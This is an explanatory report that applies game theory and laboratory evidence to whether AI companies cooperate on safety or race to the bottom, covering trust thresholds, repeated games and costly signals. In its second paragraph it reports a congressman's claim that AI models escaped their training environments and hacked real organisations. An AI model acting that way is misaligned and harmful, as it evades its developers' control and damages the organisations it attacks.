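# Trust, shared gains and shared losses: what makes AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety

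## Why AI companies might underinvest in safety, and five factors that help them cooperate

AI companies have to decide how much effort to put into safety. Safety work means testing a system before release, working out how people might misuse it, delaying the release when tests go badly and occasionally abandoning a project. This takes time and money that could have gone into building a more capable system sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risks, also notes that a developer who holds a model back for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

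Part of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people who neither built it nor bought it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares this to a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault in some 8,000 cars, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. When a court buys a biased program to assess defendants before trial, the court is the customer but the defendants are harmed. More recently, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of this harm, but a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or its insurer could pay.

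Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, argue that competition further weakens these incentives. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and each values first place above second and second above third. If one moves staff from testing to development, its expected rank rises and the others' ranks fall. The others can recover their positions by making the same cut, but if they all do, the ranking ends up roughly where it started and every system is riskier. This is a "race to the bottom", which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled in 2016, and it can continue until winning is worth very little. By November 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) listed competitive underinvestment in safety among the field's "familiar mechanisms".

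Drug companies also profit from being early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the minimum level of safety to a tolerable one. Competition can even improve safety where buyers reward it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model selling to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition among those firms generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may still invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. The companies at the front of AI development are mostly in the provider's position, so the result is less reassuring about them than about the firms that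 build on their models.

### What being first is worth

Companies would not cut safety work to move faster if speed earned them nothing. Askell and colleagues therefore assume a first-mover advantage, meaning that a company gains something by arriving before its rivals. It may lock in customers who find switching inconvenient, or secure scarce chips, data and researchers. They do not claim to know that AI works this way, and their 2019 paper is about "more pessimistic scenarios that involve at least a moderate first mover advantage". Latecomers can copy the leader's research and see what customers want and what regulators will demand, and some business scholars think these benefits usually outweigh the leader's.

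Some data now show that leads are short. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, then Google overtook it, and by spring Anthropic was the leader. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, with figures up to April 2026, finds that a model usually stays among the best available for its price for only a few months. The number of developers at that frontier rose from two to eight in three years. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 percent in a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of what it lost.

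Those numbers are discouraging for anyone hoping to win the race once and for all. But a company that delays a launch still loses market share, which tempts it to skimp on testing. If an unchanged model loses half its share in twelve weeks because rivals keep improving, then a finished model that spends twelve extra weeks in testing should launch at something like half the share it could have had. This inference is rough, and OpenRouter probably overstates the effect for the market as a whole. Its buyers can change models by editing one line of code, and *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that many applications use several models at once. Large businesses switch more slowly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate that the world forgoes about $25 billion a year by not shifting more of its usage to open models, and interprets this as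 a sign of how much customers will pay to avoid migrating.

What a developer learns also outlasts any one product. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a company carries into its next models loses around 40 to 50 percent of its value in a year, far less than a single model does. So the advantage looks moderate, and companies have to win it again with every release. Askell and colleagues' argument covers this kind of perpetual race, as long as several companies are competing to stay ahead and none has an entrenched lead. They also expect the problem to be worse when the front-runners are close together, and there are eight developers at the frontier.

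### Cooperating while competing

In the 2019 paper, a company *cooperates* if it maintains an acceptable level of safety effort and *defects* if it falls below that level, typically to move faster. A level is acceptable if most people would tolerate the remaining risk, given how bad the harm could be, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimate.

Companies can cooperate on safety while still competing over customers, prices and research results. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary that Askell and Brundage wrote with Jack Clark, says that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions". The distinction matters because cooperation between competitors is often bad for everyone else. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they all held back, but customers benefit from the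 lower prices, and antitrust law exists partly to protect that competition. A race to the bottom on safety, by contrast, hurts the public as well as the companies.

Askell and colleagues reduce the choice to a table. Two companies each cooperate or defect, and the letters stand for what one of them expects to get:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
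| **Company defects** | c | d |

These payoffs include only what the company cares about: revenue, reputation, lawsuits, and whatever concern its owners and staff have for other people. Harm to outsiders that affects none of these does not lower d. If a is no higher than d, the companies have no common interest in cooperating, and more trust between them will not create one. The public then needs regulation or liability. A *collective action problem* exists when each company prefers a to d but expects to do better by defecting.

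The last variable, p, is the probability that a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The paper's five factors are a high p and four conditions on the payoffs. The examples come from OpenAI's summary.

| Factor | In letters | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | high p | The company expects its rival to cooperate | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | high a | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
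| Low exposure | high b | Cooperating alone costs little | EU law keeps products with lead solder off the market, so a manufacturer who cheats does little damage to the rest |
| Low advantage | low c | Defecting alone gains little | A non-standard USB plug fits hardly anything |
| Shared downside | low d | Both do badly if both defect | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators founded their own safety inspectorate |

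(Readers who check the original should know that one of its footnotes swaps b and c when it restates the list. The inequality in the footnote before it has them the right way round.)

A company does better by cooperating when its expected payoff from cooperating, given p, is higher than its expected payoff from not cooperating, so a change in p or any of the four payoffs can change its decision. These five factors also affect one another. For example, a company that sees its rival gaining more from mutual cooperation has more reason to expect the rival to cooperate, so a higher a can raise p. The rest of this report focuses on trust, shared upside and shared downside, and discusses exposure and advantage only where the other three depend on them.

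### Three games

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." Whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how a company ranks the four payoffs. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives small numerical versions of three classic games. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the company choosing the row, and the second is its rival's.

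In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the ranking is c, a, d, b from best to worst:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Company defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A company does better by defecting whether its rival cooperates (0 rather than −1) or defects (−2 rather than −3). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone), though both companies would prefer mutual cooperation. Trust doesn't help in a single round, because a company certain that its rival will cooperate still gains by defecting.

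In the *Stag Hunt*, a and c change places, and mutual cooperation becomes the best outcome for both:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Company defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each company's best choice depends on what the other does. A company does better by cooperating if the other cooperates (3 rather than 2) and by defecting if the other defects (1 rather than 0), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Two companies can get stuck in mutual defection, which is worse for both, only because each doubts that the other will cooperate.

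*Chicken* takes its name from drivers who steer at each other and wait for the other to swerve. Mutual defection is the worst outcome by far:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Company defects** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each company does best by doing the opposite of the other. In two of the equilibria, one company cooperates and the other doesn't. In the third, both choose at random, and with these numbers each cooperates nine times in ten and they crash one time in a hundred. Trust discourages cooperation here, because a company that is sure its rival will swerve does best by driving straight on. Askell and colleagues say in their footnotes that their list of factors does not hold for games of this kind.

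The line about the brake fits both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, because b is the worst payoff in both. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company would still want to race even if it knew its rivals would brake, so somebody has to change the payoffs. In a Stag Hunt, a company that knew this would want to brake too, so credible reassurance might be enough. When the same companies meet repeatedly, the prospect of continued cooperation raises a and the threat of retaliation lowers c, so a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can come to resemble a Stag Hunt.

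### An older list

The five factors have a forerunner in the study of war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why states that would all be content with peace still arm against each other. He began with Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they trap a stag together but lose it if one of them chases a rabbit. He then asked what makes cooperation more likely in a Stag Hunt or a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He labelled the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, where C means cooperate, D means defect, and the first letter is the player's own move.

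Jervis named the same five factors as the 2019 list, but grouped them under three headings instead of five. He said cooperation is more likely with larger gains from CC (a), smaller losses from CD (b), smaller gains from DC (c), larger losses from DD (d) and "anything that increases each side's expectation that the other will cooperate" (p). Askell and colleagues do not cite Jervis, though they do cite later work on trust between states. They may have picked up the idea second-hand or worked it out themselves, since anyone who writes down a two-by-two game and asks what favours cooperation will arrive at much the same five factors.

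Jervis wrote more about how these factors can backfire. If mutual defection becomes harmful enough, the game turns into Chicken, where each side tries to frighten the other into giving way. Large gains from cooperation can encourage the same tactic. Charles de Gaulle, for example, won concessions by threatening to break up the Common Market, which its other members valued too much to lose. Jervis thought a state was safest when mutual defection would do it great harm but being cheated would do it little, so that it feared a general breakdown but could survive one betrayal.

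Askell and colleagues admit that their own version is too simple. It gives companies two options, while real safety effort comes in degrees. It treats defection as deliberate, though a company might defect unintentionally because it fails to foresee the effects of spending too little on safety. It also assumes that each company understands perfectly what the other does and says. In practice, it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement, and a vague agreement has no clear line to enforce. Two further simplifications make the picture gloomier than they think it is. They analyse a single round, though a real race has many, and they mostly treat companies as caring only about profit. They do not believe this is true of companies, and they warn that assuming it could become self-fulfilling.

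Of these assumptions, perfect observation does the most to make trust look easier than it is, because a company can base p only on what it can see. Jervis suggested two partial remedies, inspection and splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones. With small bargains, each side can check the other's conduct at every step and loses little if the other cheats.

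## How expectations and payoffs together decide whether cooperating pays

A company that has to choose without knowing what its rival will do can weigh the two possibilities by how likely it thinks they are. The rival cooperates with probability p and defects with probability 1 − p. The company's expected payoff is therefore pa + (1 − p)b if it cooperates and pc + (1 − p)d if it defects. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from cooperating:

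gain = p(a − c) + (1 − p)(b − d)

The company does better by cooperating whenever the weighted sum of a − c and b − d is above zero. The term a − c is what the company gains or loses by cooperating when its rival cooperates, and b − d is what it gains or loses by cooperating when the rival defects. Trust only sets the weight on each difference, so its effect depends on whether those differences are positive or negative.

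### The trust threshold

In a Stag Hunt, a − c is positive and b − d is negative, so somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1 the two cancel out. Setting the gain to zero and solving for p gives the *trust threshold*:

p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

Suppose a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2. By cooperating instead of defecting, a company gets 1 more if the other company cooperates and 2 less if it defects. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if the company thinks the other is at least twice as likely to cooperate as to defect, so p* is 2/3. Two companies that each see a 50 percent chance of the other cooperating will both defect and get 2 each, although they could each have had 4.

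Each of the four payoffs can lower the threshold:

| Change | a − c | d − b | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Shared upside: a rises from 4 to 6 | 3 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Shared downside: d falls from 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure: b rises from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage: c falls from 3 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

Raising a by one point instead of two would also have given 1/2, so one-point changes to the four payoffs are equally strong here. Larger changes have different effects. However high a goes, the company still needs some trust, because cooperating with a defector leaves it 2 points worse off than defecting too. If d falls to 0, that loss disappears and so does the threshold. Raising b to 2 also removes the threshold, but it does so by making betrayal less harmful rather than by making mutual defection as bad as betrayal.

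People in laboratories respond to this threshold, though loosely. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier Stag Hunt experiments and found more cooperation where the threshold was lower. They then had students play sixteen Stag Hunts at once, with a new partner in each of fifteen rounds. In the last round, 97 percent cooperated in the game with the lowest threshold (0.24) and 9 percent in the game with the highest (0.91). Between these extremes, a higher threshold did not always mean less cooperation. In a game with a threshold of 0.47, 40 percent cooperated, while 50 percent did in one with a threshold of 0.8. In another game, cooperation rose above 90 percent in one group of students and fell below 20 percent in another, though both faced the same payoffs.

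These sixteen games varied only b and c. Mutual cooperation was always worth 90 points and mutual defection 60. The new experiment is therefore direct evidence about exposure and advantage. It supports the claims about shared upside and shared downside only to the extent that people care about the differences a − c and d − b, regardless of which payoff changes them.

### How a change in payoffs can raise trust

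So far we have treated p as given, but Askell and colleagues point out that it partly depends on the payoffs. An example shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose two companies have the payoffs in the first row of the table, and each knows the other's payoffs but has no idea how much the other trusts it. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, describe how the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten handled such cases by treating every level of trust from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The rival cooperates only if its trust is above 2/3, so p, the chance that it cooperates, is 1/3. The company needs p to be above 2/3 to cooperate, so it defects.

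If a rises to 6 for both the company and its rival, the rival's threshold falls to 2/5, so its trust will be high enough three times in five. This raises the company's p to 3/5, above its own threshold of 2/5, so it cooperates. The higher a reduces the trust the company needs and increases the trust it has.

This works only if the gain is shared and both companies know it. If a rises for one company alone, its threshold still falls to 2/5, but its p stays at 1/3 because nothing has changed for the rival. Since 1/3 is below 2/5, the company keeps defecting. A safety programme that quietly benefits one developer may therefore achieve much less than one that visibly benefits them all.

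When both sides have the same payoffs, this reasoning leads to cooperation exactly when p* is below 1/2. Game theorists then call cooperation *risk dominant*, meaning it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or not.

Askell and colleagues also argue that more trust raises the expected value of outcomes that involve cooperation. This is partly a matter of definition, because they count an outcome's likelihood as part of its expected value. In their terms, a company has low exposure if betrayal would ruin it but is very unlikely. If p is kept separate from the payoffs, more trust doesn't change a but gives it more weight. Trust can still build between companies, because one that visibly trusts its rival more is more likely to cooperate, which gives the rival a reason to trust it more in return. Trust can also fall in the same way after a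 mistake or misunderstanding, and Askell and colleagues suggest a degree of forgiveness to protect against this.

### Where trust is useless or harmful

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, the gain from cooperating is

gain = −2p − (1 − p) = −1 − p

A company gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting if it is certain its rival will defect, and 2 less if it is certain its rival will cooperate. More trust therefore makes cooperating less attractive here, because a trusting company sees a better chance of getting the 5 for defecting while its rival cooperates.

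This contradicts a general claim in the 2019 paper. According to the footnote that swaps b and c, a company's incentive to cooperate rises with p in every game except anti-coordination games such as Chicken. In fact, it rises with p only if a + d is greater than b + c, which is always true in a Stag Hunt, never true in Chicken, and true in only some Prisoner's Dilemmas. Here a + d is 4 and b + c is 5. In Clifton's version of the game, with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, the sums are equal, and cooperating lowers a company's payoff by exactly 1 whatever it believes about its rival.

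Chicken also has a threshold, but cooperating pays below it rather than above it. With Clifton's numbers (a = 0, b = −1, c = 1, d = −10), the gain from cooperating is 9 − 10p, which is positive only when p, the chance that the rival cooperates, is below 0.9. A company that thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to hold back should hold back too, because the outcome if both race is so bad. If its confidence rises to 95 percent, it should race. A reputation for caution can therefore hurt a company, because rivals that expect it to give way have reason to race.

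The four possible cases are:

| If the rival cooperates | If the rival defects | Game | When cooperating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating is better (a > c) | Defecting is better (d > b) | Stag Hunt | When trust is above p* |
| Defecting is better (c > a) | Defecting is better (d > b) | Prisoner's Dilemma | Never |
| Defecting is better (c > a) | Cooperating is better (b > d) | Chicken | When trust is below p* |
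| Cooperating is better (a > c) | Cooperating is better (b > d) | No dilemma | Always |

A single-round Prisoner's Dilemma therefore needs different payoffs before trust can help, and the kind of change matters. Raising a from 3 to 6 in the example above turns it into a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 1/2, where trust is valuable. A fine for defecting instead lowers both c and d. A fine of less than 1 leaves the companies in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A fine between 1 and 2 puts them in Chicken, where defecting is better against a rival that cooperates but worse against one that defects. With a fine above 2, cooperating is better whatever the rival does, so trust is unnecessary.

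### What repetition changes

A real race has many rounds. To account for later rounds, let δ be how much a company values a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of how much it values the same payoff now. This fraction is low if the company is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

Suppose the rival's plan is to cooperate until betrayed and then to defect for ever. A company that always cooperates with this rival gets a in every round:

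a + δa + δ²a + … = a / (1 − δ)

A company that betrays it gets c once and d in every round after that:

c + δd + δ²d + … = c + δd / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as betraying when

δ ≥ (c − a) / (c − d)

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, this minimum is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. Raising a to 4 reduces it to 1/4, because a company then gains less from betrayal in the current round and loses more in later ones. With a at 3, lowering d from 1 to 0.5 reduces the minimum to 4/9, because it makes the retaliation worse.

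The payoff b doesn't appear in this condition at all. The calculation assumes a company that is sure of its rival's plan and is wondering whether to betray it, and such a company never expects to be the only one cooperating. Real companies are less sure. To bring in the doubt, suppose that the rival might be following either of two plans, "cooperate until betrayed" or "always defect", and that the company is choosing between the same two. With δ = 3/4, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 4 in total, of which 3 comes after the first round. The company's totals are:

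| | Rival cooperates until betrayed | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates until betrayed** | 12 | 3 |
| **Company always defects** | 8 | 4 |

For example, the 8 is 5 from the first round plus a total of 3 from all the later rounds of mutual defection. The 3 is 0 from the first round plus the same total of 3 from the later rounds.

This table is a Stag Hunt, so it has a trust threshold, which is (4 − 3)/((12 − 8) + (4 − 3)), or 1/5. With repetition, a company should cooperate if it sees even a 20 percent chance that its rival will reciprocate, whereas in a single round no amount of trust was enough to justify cooperating. The threshold is low because a company loses only 1 if it is betrayed, and only once, but gains 4 if the cooperation lasts.

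Exposure matters here too, because the company may meet a defector in the first round. If b is −5 instead of 0, the minimum δ is still 1/2, but the trust threshold at δ = 3/4 triples to 3/5. Blonski and Spagnolo noticed that economists' usual models of repeated cooperation ignore the payoff from being cheated, which makes cooperation look more plausible than it often is. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) took this payoff into account and derived a stricter minimum, the δ at which the trust threshold equals 1/2. For the original payoffs, the stricter minimum is 3/5, compared with the usual 1/2. In their experiments, when the two minimums predicted different changes in cooperation, participants' behavior matched the predictions of the stricter one.

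The threshold falls sharply as δ rises. At δ = 0.55, where cooperation is possible by the usual calculation, a company has to be 69 percent sure that its rival will cooperate, compared with 50 percent at 0.6 and about 6 percent at 0.9.

### What people do in repeated games

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers on 2,415 people, who each played several repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. After every round, the game continued with probability δ. By the seventh game, 14 percent of people cooperated in the first round when δ was below the usual minimum, compared with 49 percent when it was above and 56 percent when cooperation was also risk dominant. Cooperation rates were high only when the trust threshold was well below 1/2.

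One game in their data closely matches the example above. After rescaling, it has the same a, c, d and δ (3/4), but b is −15. By the usual calculation, players can sustain cooperation in this game, but the trust threshold is 4/5, and very few people cooperated.

Players responded much more strongly to the chance of future rounds once they had experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 percent increases cooperation by some 13 percentage points in a person's first repeated game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. AI companies have staff who can work out the incentives in advance, but they are in their first game, so it would be unwise to expect them to respond to the payoffs as sharply as practised players do.

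In a repeated game, the trust that helps is trust that a rival is a *conditional cooperator*. Askell and colleagues explain in a footnote that a company's incentive to cooperate grows with two expectations, that the rival will cooperate if the company cooperates and that it will defect if the company defects. If the rival would cooperate regardless, the company gains more by defecting. At δ = 3/4, defecting forever is worth 20, compared with 12 for cooperating. The company's own conduct must also be visible enough for the rival to respond to it.

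Permanent retaliation simplifies the mathematics because no punishment is harsher, but it also lets one false alarm end cooperation for good. Blonski and Spagnolo's theory predicts that players can be more forgiving where cooperation is less risky, so companies with a low trust threshold can overlook an apparent lapse.

### Races with an end

All this depends on the companies expecting to meet again. If they know which round is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect, as in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Then nothing they do in the second-to-last round can affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't fully follow this reasoning. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation in games of known length typically collapses near the end. They also report that Dal Bó had earlier found less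 cooperation overall in these games than in open-ended games with the same expected length. But one comparison of games in which people contribute to a common fund found contributions no higher when the end was uncertain.

For AI companies, a very fast or sudden advance could act as the last round. Askell and colleagues note that if progress is rapid enough, developing AI responsibly may be more like a single game than a repeated one, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose that a company in the example thinks there is an even chance that the next generation of models will settle the race. Its δ can then be at most 1/2, and at 1/2 the trust threshold is 1. The company would have to be certain that its rival would cooperate, whereas at δ = 3/4 a 20 percent chance was enough. Even a mistaken belief that the race is nearly over would have this effect, because the company decides based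 on what it expects.

### More than one rival

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) extends the threshold to larger groups by assuming that a single defector is enough to spoil cooperation for the rest. If a company treats its rivals' decisions as independent and thinks each rival will cooperate with probability p, then in a group of N companies the chance that all the others cooperate is p^(N − 1). This chance has to reach the two-company threshold. In the example with a threshold of 1/5, a company with seven rivals would need to be about 79 percent sure of each of them.

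Vespa and his co-authors tested this with students and a δ of 3/4. Each player got $20 if everybody cooperated and $11 if everybody defected. A lone defector got $29, and a player who cooperated while somebody else defected got $2. These payoffs give a threshold of 0.33 for two players and 0.69 for four. Going from two players to four cut cooperation in the first round from 50 percent to 3.5 percent. Lower exposure and advantage made up for the extra players at first. When defecting alone paid $21 and cooperating alone paid $10, 79 percent of players in groups of four cooperated in the first round, and 36 percent did in groups of ten. But in the later rounds the rate in the groups of four was only 41 percent, about the same as for two players with the original payoffs, as expected from the thresholds.

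The assumption that one defector ruins cooperation for everyone is probably too pessimistic for AI. A small developer that skimps on testing may barely reduce the others' sales, although a front-runner that does so could take a large share of them. The companies also watch one another and face many of the same pressures, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If a company believed that its rivals would all make the same choice, the threshold would be the same as for two companies. The students did not act as if they believed this, but they were strangers matched at random.

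They also could not talk. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a different minimum δ for players who can communicate before they choose, and finds that it predicts their cooperation where the older minimums do not. Vespa and colleagues let players exchange messages freely before a game in which cooperation after the first round had been below 1 percent. With messages, 95 percent cooperated in the first round and 80 percent in later ones. When the researchers then lowered δ until cooperation was barely sustainable, players talked just as freely but failed to cooperate.

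## Trust: how a company comes to expect cooperation from its rivals

AI companies can talk to one another and make many public promises about safety. Before relying on a promise, a company has to judge how likely an untrustworthy rival would be to make the same one.

Suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to be *safety-minded* or *opportunistic*. If the company cooperates, a safety-minded rival would rather cooperate too, while an opportunistic one would rather take advantage of it. The rival then postpones a profitable launch to finish its safety tests. Suppose 80 percent of safety-minded companies would do this, and 20 percent of opportunistic ones would, perhaps for the publicity. In a group of 50 safety-minded and 50 opportunistic companies, 50 would postpone the launch, and 40 of those would be safety-minded. The company should now be 80 percent sure that its rival is safety-minded.

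An announcement that safety comes first is much weaker evidence. If 90 percent of safety-minded companies and 80 percent of opportunistic ones would make it, then out of 50 of each, 45 safety-minded companies and 40 opportunistic ones would do so. A company that hears a rival make the announcement should therefore raise its belief that the rival is safety-minded only from 50 to 53 percent.

Both results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in:

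new odds = old odds × (chance that a safety-minded rival would do this) / (chance that an opportunistic rival would do this)

The delay multiplies the odds by 4 and the announcement by only 1.125, so it would take twelve announcements to match one delay, even if each were independent evidence. They wouldn't be independent, because a company willing to make the first would probably make the other eleven. Silence would be stronger evidence than the announcement. Only 5 of the safety-minded rivals and 10 of the opportunistic ones would say nothing, so silence should lower the company's belief that its rival is safety-minded to 1/3. Once nearly every company makes a promise, a company gains little trust by making it but loses some by refusing.

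Even a rival with good intentions may defect because it doesn't trust the company. Suppose the company is 80 percent sure that its rival is safety-minded. It thinks a safety-minded rival would feel secure enough to cooperate three times in four, and that an opportunistic one never would. Then p, the chance that the rival cooperates, is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. In a Stag Hunt with a trust threshold of 2/3, the company should still defect.

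### Signals an opportunist would not send

The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that distrustful states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. To signal that it is trustworthy, a state must take a risk that is too great for an untrustworthy state but acceptable to a trustworthy one. In the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argued that when both states are trustworthy, such a signal exists "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

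Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model and tested it. In terms of companies, two rivals meet twice, and the stakes in the first meeting are s times those in the second. Each knows its own kind but not the other's. Their payoffs in the second meeting are:

| | Both cooperate (a) | Only the rival defects (b) | Only the company defects (c) | Both defect (d) |
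|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety-minded company** | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Opportunistic company** | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Both kinds of company run the same risk by cooperating, because each loses 1 if its rival defects. Unlike a safety-minded company, an opportunist that cooperates also gives up the extra profit it could have made by cheating a cooperative rival.

Suppose that only safety-minded companies cooperate in the first meeting, and that in the second they cooperate only with a rival that cooperated before. This pattern can last if neither kind gains by imitating the other. Let t be the initial chance that the rival is safety-minded. Over the two meetings, a safety-minded company expects

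- from cooperating first: t(2s + 2) − (1 − t)s
- from defecting first: ts

It gets 2s + 2 if the rival turns out to be safety-minded too, and loses s if the rival is an opportunist. An opportunist expects

- from cooperating first: t(s + 2) − (1 − t)s
- from defecting first: 2ts

The 2 in the opportunist's first line is what it gains in the second meeting by cheating a rival it has deceived. With t at 1/3, the totals are:

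| First stakes (s) | Safety-minded company: cooperate or defect | Opportunist: cooperate or defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 or 0.13 | 0.53 or 0.27 | An opportunist gains by pretending |
| 1 | 0.67 or 0.33 | 0.33 or 0.67 | Only safety-minded companies cooperate |
| 3 | 0.67 or 1.00 | −0.33 or 2.00 | Even safety-minded companies don't dare to |

In general, the first meeting separates the two kinds when s is at least 2t and, if t is below 1/2, at most 2t/(1 − 2t). At t = 1/3, s can be anywhere from two thirds of the main stakes to twice the main stakes. At t = 1/10, it must be between 0.20 and 0.25, and at t = 1/20, between 0.10 and 0.11. So Kydd is right that a suitable first step always exists, but companies that deeply distrust each other would have to choose its size more precisely than they are likely to manage.

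A signal's total cost therefore matters less than how much more it costs an opportunist than a safety-minded company. An opportunist might well hire expensive safety researchers if their work also improves its products. Postponing a launch is better evidence because both kinds of company lose the same sales, but a safety-minded one cares more about the accident it may have prevented. Askell and colleagues infer that companies should be willing to pay for credible demonstrations that they intend to cooperate.

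In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, 321 people, almost all undergraduates, played this game in pairs. The researchers randomly gave each player one of the two sets of payoffs and called the two kinds of player benign and hostile. They told the players that the chance of a benign partner was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and varied the first stakes from 0.2 to 2 times the second.

Kydd's mechanism worked in the expected direction. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the first stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second meeting if the first stakes had been intermediate. The model predicts that benign pairs will cooperate every time in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, but their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 percent overall and at 54 percent among pairs with the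 highest initial trust. With the lowest initial trust, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes, so initial distrust was harder to overcome than Kydd had argued.

Many benign players were too pessimistic. In first meetings where cooperating would have paid better, they defected 43 percent of the time. In one high-trust condition, defecting gave them an expected 65 cents, compared with 91 for cooperating. The players who defected also learned less from their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated, and they were worse at guessing which kind of partner they had. The players couldn't talk to each other, which may explain part of the shortfall in cooperation, since free messages helped so much in the experiment by Vespa and colleagues.

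### What a rival has to see

The computer showed these players every move. AI companies can see each other's products and published test results, but not most of each other's safety effort. Accident records do little to fill that gap. Suppose careful companies have a serious accident in 2 percent of years and careless ones in 10 percent. If a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is careful, a year without an accident should raise that to only 52 percent, about as much as the announcement did. An accident would lower it to 17 percent, but only after the harm had happened.

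Inspecting the effort itself is more informative if the inspector is good. One favourable report would raise the same belief to 90 percent if the inspector can tell careful companies from careless ones nine times in ten, but only to 60 percent if the inspector is right six times in ten.

Askell and colleagues suggest that companies explain their decisions about releases, admit visitors and open their systems to detailed scrutiny, for example by paying outsiders to find faults. Outside evaluators working within a company could see more of its routine effort than visitors could. But Askell and colleagues don't recommend complete openness. Companies have good reasons to withhold private data and systems that people could easily misuse, and publishing everything would not guarantee accountability.

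Being visible can also help a company intimidate its rivals. Clifton points out that a driver in the game of Chicken has less reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. A company that could prove it had committed to a launch date, whatever its tests found, might frighten a more cautious rival into holding back. It is therefore safer to encourage companies to be open about their safety effort than about every commitment they make.

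Askell and colleagues, like Jervis, favour small steps, which they think offer less temptation to cheat. This is hard to reconcile with Kydd's model, in which a step builds trust only if it is large enough that some opportunists would refuse it. A step that tempts nobody to cheat is safe, but an opportunist will take it as readily as anyone else, and can then keep cooperating until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

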